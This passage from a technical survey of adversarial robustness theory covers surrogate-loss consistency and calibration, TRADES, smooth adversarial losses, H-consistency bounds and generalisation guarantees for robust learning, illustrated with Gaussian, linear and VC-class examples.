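Some attack attains this highest value. The same equality holds for the surrogate risk, and Frank shows that any attack optimal for the surrogate is also optimal for the zero-one loss.

In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.5, the best attack shifts each class by 0.5 towards the other, so the means become −0.5 and 0.5. The lowest ordinary error on the shifted data is 30.9%, which equals the adversarial error of the threshold at 0. At ε = 1, the attacker can move both classes onto the same Gaussian, and no classifier can have an error below 50%.

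Once the attack is fixed, the learner has an ordinary classification problem and can treat each input separately. Let η* be the probability that an input in the attacked data has label +1. If the data have a density and ε is positive, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when, under some optimal attack, the inputs with η* = 1/2 have total probability zero. At these inputs, a score of zero minimises the expected value of a convex loss.

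By this criterion, the Gaussian failure depends heavily on equal class sizes. Suppose one class makes up 60% of the data. If ε is large enough for the adversary to move both classes onto the same Gaussian, η* is 0.6 everywhere or 0.4 everywhere, depending on which class is larger. The best classifier is then unique up to degeneracy and always predicts the larger class. For smaller ε, η* equals 1/2 only at a single point, which has probability zero. Convex losses are therefore consistent for these data at every ε. Uniqueness also often failed at only a few values of ε in Frank's one-dimensional examples with unequal class sizes.

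### From excess loss to excess error

Consistency concerns only the limit, and real training stops somewhere above the minimum. A surrogate risk bound limits the excess error (the error above its minimum) in terms of the excess surrogate risk. Without an adversary, a result of Bartlett and colleagues for convex losses states that an excess error of θ requires an excess surrogate risk of at least

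Ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C*_φ((1 + θ)/2).

In standard binary classification, an excess error of θ implies an excess hinge loss of at least θ, or an excess logistic loss of at least about θ²/2 when θ is small. An excess logistic loss of 0.005 can therefore accompany an excess error of 10 percentage points.

Frank extends such bounds to the adversarial case. The simplest applies when some classifier has zero adversarial error, for example when the classes are more than 2ε apart. The lowest surrogate risk is then also zero, and the excess adversarial error is at most 1/φ(0) times the excess surrogate risk. This bound is the inequality for individual examples averaged over the data, but here it also guarantees that minimising the surrogate risk minimises the adversarial error. Convex losses are fully consistent in this case. If the true class of every image in a dataset remains clear after any allowed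 perturbation, the dataset meets this condition, and the convexity of the loss does not explain why trained networks fall short of perfect robust accuracy.

When zero adversarial error is impossible, a linear bound still holds if the attacked data keep some distance from evenly mixed labels. Suppose |η* − 1/2| is at least α everywhere under an optimal attack on the surrogate, and C*_φ(1/2 − α) is below φ(0). Then

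excess adversarial error ≤ ((3 + √5)/2) × excess surrogate risk / (φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2 − α)).

The constant is about 2.618. The bound for ordinary classification is the same formula without this constant, so the adversary weakens the guarantee by a factor of less than three. The table gives the full multiplier of the excess surrogate risk.

| α | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
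| 0.25 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 130 |
| 0.01 | 131 | 13,000 |

The constant comes from balancing two cases in the proof. In both, the optimal attack moves an example with label +1 to x*, and the classifier is right at x* but wrong somewhere else in the ball, so the worst-case loss is at least φ(0). If the score at x* is at least some cutoff β, the loss there is at most φ(β), and the worst-case loss exceeds it by at least φ(0) − φ(β). If the score is below β, it is too close to zero for an input where one label is clearly more likely, and the excess conditional risk is at least φ(β) − C*_φ(1/2 − α). The choice of β divides the gap φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2 − α) into a share t for high scores and 1 − t for low ones. The resulting factors are 1/t and 1 + 1/(1 − t), which are equal when t² − 3t + 1 = 0. This gives t ≈ 0.382 and 1/t ≈ 2.618.

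For adversarially consistent losses, α can be set to 0, and the bound then holds for every distribution. With the ρ-margin loss it gives a multiplier of 5.2, but Frank notes that earlier work has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier of 1 holds because the ρ-margin loss is never below the zero-one loss, and the two worst-case losses are equal when an adversarial Bayes classifier is given the scores ρ and −ρ. Their minimum values are therefore the same, so the excess error cannot be larger than the excess loss.

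The condition on α applies to the data after the attack, and it can fail even when each original input determines its label. Suppose class −1 is uniform on the interval from −1 to 0 and class +1 on the interval from 0 to 1, with equal class sizes. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can shift both classes onto the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, where η* is 1/2 throughout. Frank leaves open which data distributions guarantee a positive α.

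A third bound covers convex losses whenever the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, even if η* comes arbitrarily close to 1/2. It depends on how much of the attacked data lies near evenly mixed labels. Let H(u) be the smallest concave function that is never below the share of attacked data with |η* − 1/2| ≤ u. For a small excess surrogate risk z, let u = Ψ⁻¹(z/6). Then

excess adversarial error ≤ 6u + 6√(−2e H(u) ln(2H(u))).

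The right side tends to zero with z, so the bound proves convergence, but it can be very slow. If H(u) is proportional to u, as it roughly is for the Gaussians, the bound shrinks like √z for the hinge loss and like the fourth root of z for the logistic loss, up to logarithmic factors.

The constants are also large. For Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 1 apart, and with ε = 0.25, Frank's estimate is H(u) ≤ 32u. With the hinge loss, the excess surrogate risk must fall to about 0.00003 before the bound limits the excess error to even 50 percentage points. Frank regards some of the constants as artefacts of the proof, and nobody knows how far the bound could be improved.

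### Moving the threshold

The classifiers in the counterexamples do poorly only because they use zero as the threshold for their scores. If the classifier on the uniform ball predicted +1 only for scores above 2/n, it would predict −1 everywhere and have the lowest possible error. Frank cites Li and Telgarsky (2023), who proved a surrogate bound for convex losses when the learner may choose the threshold after training.

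This works for the hinge loss because, once scores are clipped to the range from −1 to 1, the worst-case hinge risk is exactly twice the adversarial error averaged over all thresholds in that range. Clipping never raises the hinge loss. If a is the lowest clipped score in the ball around an example with label +1, the worst-case hinge loss is 1 − a. The adversary succeeds when the threshold is at or above a, which has probability (1 − a)/2 for a threshold drawn uniformly from the range. The same relation holds for label −1.

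At least one threshold does no worse than this average, and the lowest hinge risk is twice the lowest adversarial error. For every data distribution, the best threshold therefore has an excess adversarial error of at most half the excess hinge risk. In the counterexample, only thresholds between −1/n and 1/n give an error of 100%. This interval always includes zero, but it becomes a vanishing share of the range as n grows.

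Finding a good threshold requires comparing adversarial errors, and for a neural network that comparison relies on an imperfect attack. Even so, the calculation shows that the hinge loss's failure is limited in scope.

### The shape of the best classifiers

The same averaging over thresholds underlies a geometric view of adversarial training. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, start from a formula that splits the adversarial error into the ordinary error and a penalty. For a definite classifier, the penalty is the share of examples that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Dividing the penalty by ε gives a kind of boundary length, weighted by data density. Minimising the adversarial error therefore favours classifiers with short boundaries that run through regions with little data.

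If the classifier may output any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes convex, and its solutions yield adversarial Bayes classifiers. Bungert and Schmitt derive a dual form of the penalty, a maximum over all ways of moving each input at random inside its ball. This form gives subgradients, which replace gradients where the penalty is not differentiable. Bungert and Schmitt do not expect solutions to be unique in general.

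For small ε, the solutions cannot differ much. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare adversarial Bayes classifiers with the ordinary Bayes classifier. They assume that the class densities cross at a clear angle along the ordinary boundary. In any bounded region, the two decision boundaries then lie within a distance proportional to √ε of each other if the ordinary boundary may have corners, and proportional to ε if it is smooth. An earlier estimate was ε^(1/(d + 2)) for d inputs. Ignoring constants, with 784 inputs and ε = 0.01, the earlier estimate is 0.994 and √ε is 0.1.

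Under these conditions, any two adversarial Bayes classifiers can disagree only in a thin layer around the ordinary boundary. This rules out disagreements like the one between the two constant classifiers, unless ε is large compared with the structure of the data. It does not show that all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy, so it does not prove that convex losses are consistent for small ε.

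### More than two classes

The characterisation and the bounds are for two classes, but the counterexample extends to cross-entropy with any number of classes K. Suppose all K classes are uniform on the same ball of radius ε, and the classifier gives class 1 a score of 1/n at the centre, class 2 a score of 1/n everywhere else, and all other scores zero. As n grows, the worst-case cross-entropy tends to its minimum, ln K. The adversarial error is still 100%, whereas a constant prediction would be right for one example in K, giving an error of 90% with ten classes.

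García Trillos and colleagues proved that adversarial Bayes classifiers exist when there are several classes, and rewrote the problem as one of optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that the optimal attack is unique if each class has a density and the attacker's cost of moving data meets certain conditions. Even then, there may be more than one way to divide the data according to which classes the attack merges.

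A hard limit of ε on each move does not always give a unique attack, even with two classes. In the Gaussian example with ε = 1.2, the attacker can move both means to 0 or both to 0.2, and either attack gives an error of 50%. Morris and colleagues hope that their estimate for boundaries with corners will help with several classes, where three or more regions can meet at a point.

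## What changes when the model class is restricted

The consistency theorems for all measurable functions apply to classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches the lowest value any such function could reach. A linear model or a network of fixed size may never get near that value. The best it can achieve is the lowest adversarial error within the hypothesis set H, the family of functions the model can represent. A loss that is consistent for all measurable functions can fail to be consistent for a particular H, because changing the parameters to improve the score at one input may worsen it at another.

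### Definitions relative to H

A surrogate is H-consistent if it meets the earlier definition of adversarial consistency when the classifiers, and both minimum values, are restricted to H.

H-calibration makes the same comparison at one input. Suppose the input x has label +1 with probability η. Write C(f, x, η) for the conditional surrogate risk of f there and A(f, x, η) for its conditional adversarial error. Let C* and A* be the lowest values that functions in H can reach at that x and η. The surrogate is H-calibrated if, for every x, every η and every tolerance t > 0, some δ > 0 guarantees for all f in H that

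C(f, x, η) < C*(x, η) + δ implies A(f, x, η) < A*(x, η) + t.

H-consistency reduces to calibration when all the data lie at a single input, so calibration is necessary for consistency. It is also sufficient if H contains a single function that comes close to the best value at every input, a property that Ingo Steinwart called minimisability in 2007. This property holds in ordinary classification with unrestricted functions, because the learner can set the score at each input separately. It can fail under attack, because the perturbation balls around neighbouring inputs overlap, or when H is small, because all the scores depend on the same few parameters.

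### Linear models and a corrected claim

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, began this line of work with linear scores f(x) = w·x, where the weights have Euclidean length 1 and the inputs lie in the unit ball. The attack is an ℓ2 perturbation. The closed form for linear models then gives an adversarial zero-one loss of 1 exactly when the clean margin is at most ε.

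Bao and colleagues applied φ to the clean margin and asked which losses are calibrated. If both labels are equally likely, a convex φ has its lowest average loss at a score of zero. But every score between −ε and ε counts as an error for both labels, so zero is one of the worst scores. So no convex loss is calibrated for these models.

They proposed replacements that they called quasi-concave even losses. For these losses, φ(α) + φ(−α) never increases as the score α moves away from zero. Examples include the shifted sigmoid and the shifted ramp, min(1, max(0, (1 − α + β)/2)), where β is the shift.

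The 2020 paper contained two mistakes, and after questions from Awasthi and colleagues the authors published a complete rewrite in 2021. The original definition of calibration took the lowest conditional risk over all inputs as well as all functions. With weights of length 1, however, the score at x cannot exceed the length of x, so inputs near the origin cannot reach the same values as inputs near the edge. Under the correct definition a loss must satisfy

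φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α with ε < α ≤ 1,

where the original had required this only at α = 1. The shifted sigmoid still passes for every positive shift. The shifted ramp passes only if β lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, a much narrower range than the original 0 to 2. The rewrite also withdrew the statement that calibration always implies consistency.

In the rewrite, Bao and colleagues tested linear classifiers that separate the digit 0 from each of the other nine digits in MNIST, with ε = 0.1 and a shift of 0.5. Averaged over the nine tasks, the adversarial error was 10.3% for the ramp loss, 11.4% for the hinge loss, 13.0% for the sigmoid loss and 28.6% for the logistic loss. They read this as support for the non-convex losses, but calibration did not predict which loss would do well here. By their own corrected condition, the ramp loss is not calibrated at a shift of 0.5, so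 the sigmoid is the only calibrated loss of the four, and the hinge loss did better than the sigmoid on seven of the nine tasks.

Convex losses can be calibrated for linear models if no input has evenly mixed labels. Massart's noise condition requires |2η − 1| to be at least ξ everywhere. Under this condition, the hinge loss is calibrated for any positive ξ, and the logistic loss is calibrated if ξ is greater than tanh(ε/2). At ε = 0.1 this threshold is about 0.05, so the logistic loss is calibrated if η stays outside the range from 0.475 to 0.525.

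### A score that changes sign inside the ball

Adversarial training applies the surrogate loss φ to the worst margin in the ball, not to the clean margin. Awasthi and colleagues showed that convex losses fail in this form too, and their result also covers linear models, multi-layer networks and the set of all measurable functions.

The proof concerns one input x whose two labels are equally likely. Let m and M be the lowest and highest scores in the ball around x. The worst margin is m for label +1 and −M for label −1, so the conditional surrogate risk is ½φ(m) + ½φ(−M). By convexity, this is at least φ((m − M)/2), which is at least φ(0) because m ≤ M and φ never increases.

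A network with two hidden units can come as close to φ(0) as we like and still be wrong for both labels. Choose a vector v of length 1 perpendicular to x, and let

f(x′) = u max(0, v·x′) − u max(0, −v·x′) = u v·x′, with u > 0.

In the ball around x, this score ranges from −uε to uε, so the conditional surrogate risk is φ(−uε). For the logistic loss with ε = 0.5, the risk is 0.718 at u = 0.1 and 0.696 at u = 0.01, compared with the lower bound of 0.693. For every positive u, the ball contains both positive and negative scores, so the conditional adversarial error is 1. If x is more than ε from the origin, another network in the same family is positive throughout the ball and has a conditional error of 1/2. The surrogate is therefore not calibrated. The printed proof uses a score of zero and counts it as wrong for both labels, but the argument does not need that convention.

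Linear scores with weights of length 1 cannot shrink in this way, because their values always span 2ε across the ball, but they fail more plainly. If the score at x is s, the conditional surrogate risk is ½φ(s − ε) + ½φ(−s − ε), which for a convex φ is lowest at s = 0. With the logistic loss and ε = 0.5, this risk is 0.974 at s = 0, where the adversary succeeds for both labels, and 1.016 at s = 0.6, where the adversary succeeds for only one.

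*A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) strengthened an earlier version of these results by letting δ depend on x and η. This makes calibration easier to achieve, but convex losses still do not achieve it.

The supremum-based ρ-margin loss is calibrated for every symmetric model class H, meaning one that contains −f whenever it contains f. If f takes both signs within the perturbation ball, the worst-case loss is 1, its maximum, for either label, so keeping the scores close to zero does not lower it.

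### Calibrated but not consistent

Calibration is not enough when the same weights must classify several inputs. Suppose 60% of the data lie at (0.2, 0) with label +1 and 40% lie at (0.8, 0) with label −1. Suppose also that the scores are linear, with unit-length weights and no offset, and that we use ε = 0.1 and the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.5.

| Weights | Clean margins | Adversarial error (%) | Worst-case ρ-margin loss |
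|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 and −0.8 | 40 | 0.88 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.2 and 0.8 | 60 | 0.60 |

No other weights of length 1 give a value below the lower figure in either of the last two columns. Minimizing the surrogate therefore leads to the classifier with the higher adversarial error, although the loss is calibrated and both labels are certain. The larger group is so close to the origin that its worst margin cannot exceed 0.1, and classifying it correctly lowers its loss only from 1 to 0.8, compared with a drop from 1 to 0 for the smaller group.

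An unrestricted learner could assign a score of ρ throughout the ball around one input and −ρ throughout the ball around the other, with zero loss and zero error. This freedom makes the ρ-margin loss consistent for all measurable functions, a result that Frank and Niles-Weed also credit to simultaneous work by Mao and colleagues.

Awasthi and colleagues state the negative result in general form: no supremum-based surrogate built from a continuous, non-increasing φ is consistent for linear models with weights of length 1. The two inputs show why. Let the groups be almost equal in size, with the slightly larger one at a distance a just above ε and the other at a greater distance b. The surrogate favours the smaller group if

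φ(−b − ε) − φ(b − ε) > φ(−a − ε) − φ(a − ε).

The left side is at least as large as the right, because φ never increases and the interval on the left contains the one on the right. It is strictly larger if φ decreases between a − ε and b − ε, as the hinge, logistic, exponential and ρ-margin losses do for small enough a.

This failure occurs even without an adversary. At ε = 0, the two ρ-margin losses in the example are 0.76 and 0.60, so the same wrong classifier still has the lower loss.

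Linearity does not cause the ρ-margin loss to fail either. If the weights may have any length, w = (5, 0) raises the worst margin of the larger group to 0.5, and the total loss falls to 0.40, the same as the adversarial error. The worst-case ρ-margin loss is never below the adversarial zero-one loss, and multiplying the scores by a large enough constant makes the two averages arbitrarily close. Their lowest values are therefore equal in any H closed under multiplication by positive constants. In such a set, the excess adversarial error is at most the excess surrogate risk, so the worst-case ρ-margin loss is H-consistent.

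Allowing weights of any length helps less with convex losses. In the example, the worst-case logistic loss then has its minimum of 0.673 near w = (−0.82, 0), and every positive first weight gives a loss above 0.693. The learner still has an error of 60%.

### The unit circle

Awasthi and colleagues illustrated their theorem with two simulations that use the same kind of linear score. In the first, the inputs are uniform on the unit circle and ε = √2/2. Inputs between 0° and 90° and between 270° and 360° have label +1, and inputs between 180° and 270° have label −1. Between 90° and 180°, the label is −1 with probability 3/4 and +1 otherwise.

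To simplify, we replace each example labeled −1 with its reflection through the origin, labeled +1, which leaves every margin unchanged. Half of the data then lie between 0° and 90°, 7/16 between −90° and 0°, and 1/16 between 90° and 180°. A classifier whose weights point in the direction t classifies correctly under attack only the examples within 45° of t. The best choice is therefore t = 45°, which gives an adversarial error of 50%.

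In the second simulation, the labels are deterministic and a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. Class +1 is uniform on a vertical segment that runs from (0.109, 0) up to the unit circle, and class −1 is uniform on the reflection of that segment through the origin. A weight vector along the horizontal axis gives every example a clean margin of 0.109, which is slightly more than ε = 0.1, so the adversarial error is zero.

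The table gives the error and direction of the classifier that minimises each loss. The hinge, sigmoid and logistic losses are shifted by 0.2 and applied to the clean margin.

| Loss | Circle, error (%) | Circle, direction | Segments, error (%) | Segments, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 52.57 | 8.1° | 7.81 | 77.6° |
| Logistic | 52.58 | 8.1° | 7.63 | 76.4° |
| Sigmoid | 52.61 | 7.6° | 7.77 | 77.3° |
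| ρ-margin, ρ = 0.109 | not tested | not tested | 0 | 0° |
| Best possible | 50.00 | 45° | 0 | 0° |

The sigmoid is calibrated and the other two common losses are not, yet all three give nearly the same classifier. (The paper also lists a shifted ramp as a calibrated loss that fails, but its printed results match a shift of 0.2, which is outside the calibrated range in both simulations.)

The hinge loss is the simplest example of what goes wrong. No margin here can exceed 1, so the hinge loss is 1 minus the margin, and minimising it maximises the average margin. On the circle, the average margin is highest in a direction pulled towards the heavier side. Taking the worst case only adds ε to every example's loss, so for these models, adversarial training with the hinge loss produces the same classifier as ordinary training, whatever the radius.

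The proof of the general theorem also uses the circle, but this leaves a gap. For a supremum-based surrogate, the slope of the risk at 45° is proportional to φ(−2ε) − φ(0), so 45° can be a minimum only if those two values are equal. For the ρ-margin loss, both values are 1, and the worst-case version of the loss is in fact minimized at 45° on this circle. Awasthi and colleagues obtain further conditions on φ by changing the size of the arcs, but in their construction this also changes ε. Ruling out the ρ-margin loss at a fixed ε requires an example like the one with two inputs.

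### Conditions that restore consistency

Every label on the segments is certain, so the hinge loss is calibrated for these data, according to Bao and colleagues' result on Massart's condition. The hinge loss still leaves an adversarial error of 7.8%, although zero is possible. Most of each segment lies far from the horizontal axis, so tilting the weights upwards raises the average margin but brings the few examples near the axis within reach of the attack.

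Awasthi and colleagues therefore require two things of the data and H together:

1. Some function in H has an adversarial error of zero.
2. Some function in H attains the lowest ordinary surrogate risk, the average of φ over clean margins, that any measurable function could attain.

Under these conditions, a calibrated supremum-based surrogate is H-consistent for the data in question. The supremum-based ρ-margin loss is calibrated for every symmetric H. For calibrated losses applied to the clean margin, the second condition need only hold approximately, though the guarantee is then correspondingly weaker. For linear models, the first condition can be replaced by the requirement that the best linear classifier perform as well as the best classifier of any kind.

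The second condition is hard to meet because a practitioner would have to know the achievable margin before choosing the loss. The successful ρ-margin loss in the table has ρ = 0.109, which is exactly the distance between the data and the vertical axis, so horizontal weights bring it to zero. At ρ = 0.2 the loss is still calibrated, but no weights of length 1 bring it to zero on these data. Minimising it gives a direction of about 40° and an adversarial error of about 2.6%.

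A simpler condition covers the convex losses used in practice. If functions in H can bring the worst-case surrogate arbitrarily close to zero, minimising it brings the adversarial error to zero, because that error is at most the surrogate divided by φ(0). For the hinge, logistic and exponential losses, this condition holds whenever H contains a classifier with zero adversarial error and is closed under multiplication by positive constants. On the segments, adversarial training fails because the weights are restricted to length 1. Horizontal weights of length 112 would make every worst margin greater than 1, so the worst-case hinge loss would be zero and training would succeed.

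### TRADES

TRADES starts from a different upper bound. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, objected that earlier defences had replaced the zero-one loss with a surrogate with little guarantee of how tight the approximation was. They split the adversarial error as Bungert and Schmitt later did, into the ordinary error and a boundary error, which comes from examples that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of a different prediction. For two classes, TRADES gives each part its own surrogate and minimises

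E[ φ(y f(x)) + max φ(f(x) f(x′)/λ) ], with the maximum over x′ in the ball around x.

The label appears only in the first term. The second term is large when the score changes sign inside the ball, whether or not the prediction at x is correct. If an example with label +1 has a score of −3 throughout its ball, the logistic loss gives a first term of 3.05 and, with λ = 1, a second term of only 0.0001. The parameter λ sets the balance between accuracy on clean inputs and stability. With more than two classes, TRADES uses the cross-entropy on the clean input and penalises the divergence between the predicted probabilities at x and x′. A PGD attack searches for the x′ that maximises this divergence.

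The theory bounds the two parts separately. Scale φ so that φ(0) = 1. Whenever an example contributes to the boundary error, the product f(x) f(x′) is zero or negative somewhere in the ball, so the second term is at least 1. For the ordinary error, Zhang and colleagues use the bound of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, with the same function Ψ as before. Together these give

adversarial error − lowest ordinary error ≤ Ψ⁻¹(excess ordinary surrogate risk) + E[ max φ(f(x) f(x′)/λ) ].

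The left side of the TRADES bound compares a classifier's adversarial error with the lowest ordinary error rather than the lowest adversarial error, so the bound cannot show that TRADES finds the most robust classifier. For the two Gaussians with means −1 and 1 at ε = 1, the lowest adversarial error is 50% and the lowest ordinary error is 15.9%, so the right side is at least 0.34 for every classifier, including the most robust one. In 2023, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues proved in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* that the TRADES loss is not H-consistent in general.

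### Smooth adversarial losses

The same paper proposes smooth adversarial losses as an alternative, and *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) develops a version for comp-sum losses, a family that includes cross-entropy. The idea is easiest to see with two classes. The ρ-margin loss has a slope of at most 1/ρ, so its worst-case value cannot exceed its value at the clean input by more than 1/ρ times the largest change in the score. Since e^(−m/ρ) is never below the ρ-margin loss of m,

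worst-case ρ-margin loss ≤ e^(−y f(x)/ρ) + (1/ρ) max |f(x′) − f(x)|.

The right side has a useful gradient for misclassified examples, which the ρ-margin loss lacks. It adds a stability term to a loss on the clean input, as TRADES does, but unlike TRADES, it is an upper bound on a loss that is calibrated for every symmetric H.

The guarantee takes the form of an H-consistency bound, which holds for each classifier in H and not only in the limit:

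excess adversarial error + M₀ ≤ K × (excess surrogate risk + M₁),

where K depends on the surrogate. M₀ and M₁ are minimisability gaps, one for the adversarial zero-one loss and one for the surrogate. Each is the lowest risk in H minus the average of the lowest conditional risks, where a different function in H may serve each input. The theorem requires H to be symmetric and locally ρ-consistent. The second requirement means that, for each input, some function in H keeps its scores in the same order throughout the ball, with gaps of at least ρ. The example with two inputs violates it at ρ = 0.5, since no weights of length 1 keep the score at (0.2, 0) more than 0.1 from zero throughout the ball.

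The bound implies consistency only if the gaps vanish. This is a strong assumption under attack, although *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* describes it as the most common case. For the earlier pair of nearby inputs with η = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the lowest conditional error is 10% at each, but the lowest adversarial error is 50%, so M₀ is 0.4 even when H contains every measurable function. Both gaps vanish if the classes are more than 2ε apart and H can fit them all with large enough margins, but convex losses are also consistent under those conditions.

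Both papers report that their losses outperform TRADES. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a longer treatment of the same H-consistency bounds, is the source of the new method whose lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 shrank to 0.60 points under AutoAttack. It also reports substantially higher clean accuracy. The gain may have little to do with the guarantee, because changing the loss also changes the balance between clean accuracy and stability.

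### How much this explains about deep networks

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that uncalibrated losses may explain why adversarially trained networks are much less accurate under attack than on clean data. The evidence for this is weak for image classifiers.

The proof that convex losses are not calibrated depends on an input with evenly mixed labels, but most photographs in CIFAR-10 clearly show one class. The counterexamples for linear models require weights of fixed length. A network with an unconstrained final layer can multiply its scores by any constant, although weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages this. If such a network could classify every point in every perturbation ball correctly, minimising its worst-case cross-entropy would also eliminate the adversarial error.

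Inconsistency would also show up as a surrogate risk close to its minimum alongside an adversarial error well above its minimum. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 54.2% of test images under PGD. Each misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or 0.693, so the average worst-case cross-entropy on the test images was at least 0.542 × 0.693, or 0.376, which is well above zero. Nobody knows the lowest value the architecture could reach, so inconsistency remains possible, but the high error can be explained without it.

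Changing the surrogate has had a modest effect in practice. A loss with an H-consistency guarantee outperforms TRADES, but the margin is small compared with the gap of nearly 30 points on RobustBench between the network of Mądry and colleagues and the leading network.

The theorems apply more directly when a model cannot fit all the perturbation balls, as happened with the smallest MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues. Training must then trade robustness on some examples for robustness on others. A convex loss may lead to a poor tradeoff, because a few examples with large negative margins can outweigh many that are only just wrong. The ρ-margin loss caps the loss from any one example, but gradient descent may then fail to correct the examples that the model gets wrong.

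## Why a low training loss may not carry over to new data

Training minimises the worst-case loss on a finite set of examples, and a network can be robust on those examples without being robust on new ones. Yin and colleagues report that a residual network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 reaches about 96% robust accuracy on the training images but only 47% on the test images. The generalisation gap is the difference between the average loss on new data and on the training data. Standard bounds on this gap depend on how flexible the model class is, or on how much any single example affects the trained model. Taking the supremum of the loss over the ball of allowed perturbations weakens both kinds of bound.

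### The complexity of the worst margin

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random signs. For n examples z₁, …, zₙ and independent random signs σᵢ, each +1 or −1, it is

ℛ = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ].

If the worst-case loss always lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

average on new data ≤ average on the training set + 2ℛ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

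where ℛ is the complexity of the worst-case losses. For the ρ-margin loss, this is at most 1/ρ times the complexity of the worst margins.

For a linear score in d dimensions, the worst margin is the clean margin minus ε‖w‖*. Yin and colleagues bounded its complexity for ℓ∞ perturbations. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to any ℓr perturbation and halved the constant. If the weights have ℓp norm at most W, then

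ℛ(worst margins) ≤ ℛ(clean margins) + εW max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1) / (2√n).

The extra term arises because the adversary subtracts the same amount, ε‖w‖*, from every margin. The definition of ℛ multiplies this amount by the average of the random signs. Large weights increase the fit when that average is negative, and setting the weights to zero avoids any loss when it is positive. The average is typically about 1/√n in size and is negative half the time, which gives 1/(2√n). The factor containing d is the largest dual norm that the limit on the weights allows. Both papers also prove lower bounds of the same form, so a better proof could improve only the constant.

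For 10,000 images of 784 pixels, each with Euclidean length at most 10, and weights with ℓ2 norm at most 1, the clean complexity is at most 10/√10,000 = 0.1. An adversary with ε = 0.25 in the ℓ∞ norm adds 0.25 × √784/(2 × 100) = 0.035. With ρ = 1, this widens the bound on the generalisation gap by 7 percentage points.

If the weights instead have ℓ1 norm at most 1, the power of d disappears and the extra term is only 0.00125. But that limit is much stricter, so the classifier may be unable to reach the same margins. Awasthi and colleagues show that the extra term does not depend on d whenever 1/r + 1/p is at least 1. This includes ℓ2 perturbations with ℓ2-limited weights. However, the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ ball in this example has radius 7, and using it gives the same extra term as before, 0.035. The dependence on dimension therefore reflects how the Euclidean size of an ℓ∞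 ball grows with the number of pixels.

For neural networks with a limit on the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch a vector), Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity under attack is at least proportional to ε√(d/n). Ordinary bounds depend on d only logarithmically. Yin and colleagues suggest limiting the ℓ1 norms of the weights for these networks too.

PAC-Bayes bounds, another kind, depend on how much random noise the weights can tolerate. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, start from a version in which an ℓ2 adversary changes the formula only by adding ε to the maximum input length. If that length is 10 and ε = 0.5, the main term grows by only 5%. The large gap on CIFAR-10 would then have to come from other parts of the bound, such as larger weights or smaller margins.

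### When every perfect fit is a bad choice

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that, with enough training data, minimising the training error also nearly minimises the error on new data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this guarantee fails under attack, even for a class with VC dimension 1.

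Their construction can be described with 3n non-overlapping perturbation balls. Every example is at the centre of a ball and has label +1. Each function in the class predicts +1 everywhere except at n points, called holes, each in a different ball. There is one function for each choice of n balls, and no two functions share a hole. The VC dimension is at most 1, because only one function can predict −1 at any given point, so no pair of points can receive both the labels (−1, +1) and (−1, −1).

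Suppose the data come from 2n of the balls, chosen at random. One function has all its holes in the other n balls, so its adversarial error is zero. A learner with n training examples can find a function with no holes in the balls it has seen, which gives a worst-case training loss of zero. But the training examples don't show which of the unseen balls contain data. On average, at least half of the learned function's holes lie in balls that contain data, so at least a quarter of new examples are open to attack, even though the clean error is always zero.

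Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every n into a single class for which no amount of data is enough. Every proper learner, meaning one that must output a function from the class, fails on it, so exact maximisation or a better surrogate would not help.

An improper learner, which may output a function outside the class, can succeed. In this example, the majority vote of any three functions is +1 everywhere, because no two of them share a hole. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner works for every class of finite VC dimension and every kind of perturbation, but the amount of data their method needs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

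Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced the number of training examples needed to linear growth in the VC dimension, with a much simpler method. It draws many random resamples of the training set, minimises the worst-case training error on each, and takes a majority vote. If some function in the class has zero adversarial error, the vote's error with n training examples and VC dimension v is at most proportional to v/n, plus a term for the confidence level. A single minimiser can fail because the attacker sees it before choosing the perturbation. But usually only a small share of the minimisers are wrong at any one perturbed input, so the attacker rarely finds a point where most of them are wrong.

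The number of minimisers must grow with the dual VC dimension, whereas three are enough in ordinary classification. For a class with VC dimension v, the dual VC dimension is about v if the classifiers are linear, but it can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when v = 10. Montasser proves that for some classes no learner can succeed with fewer calls to the minimiser, however many examples it has.

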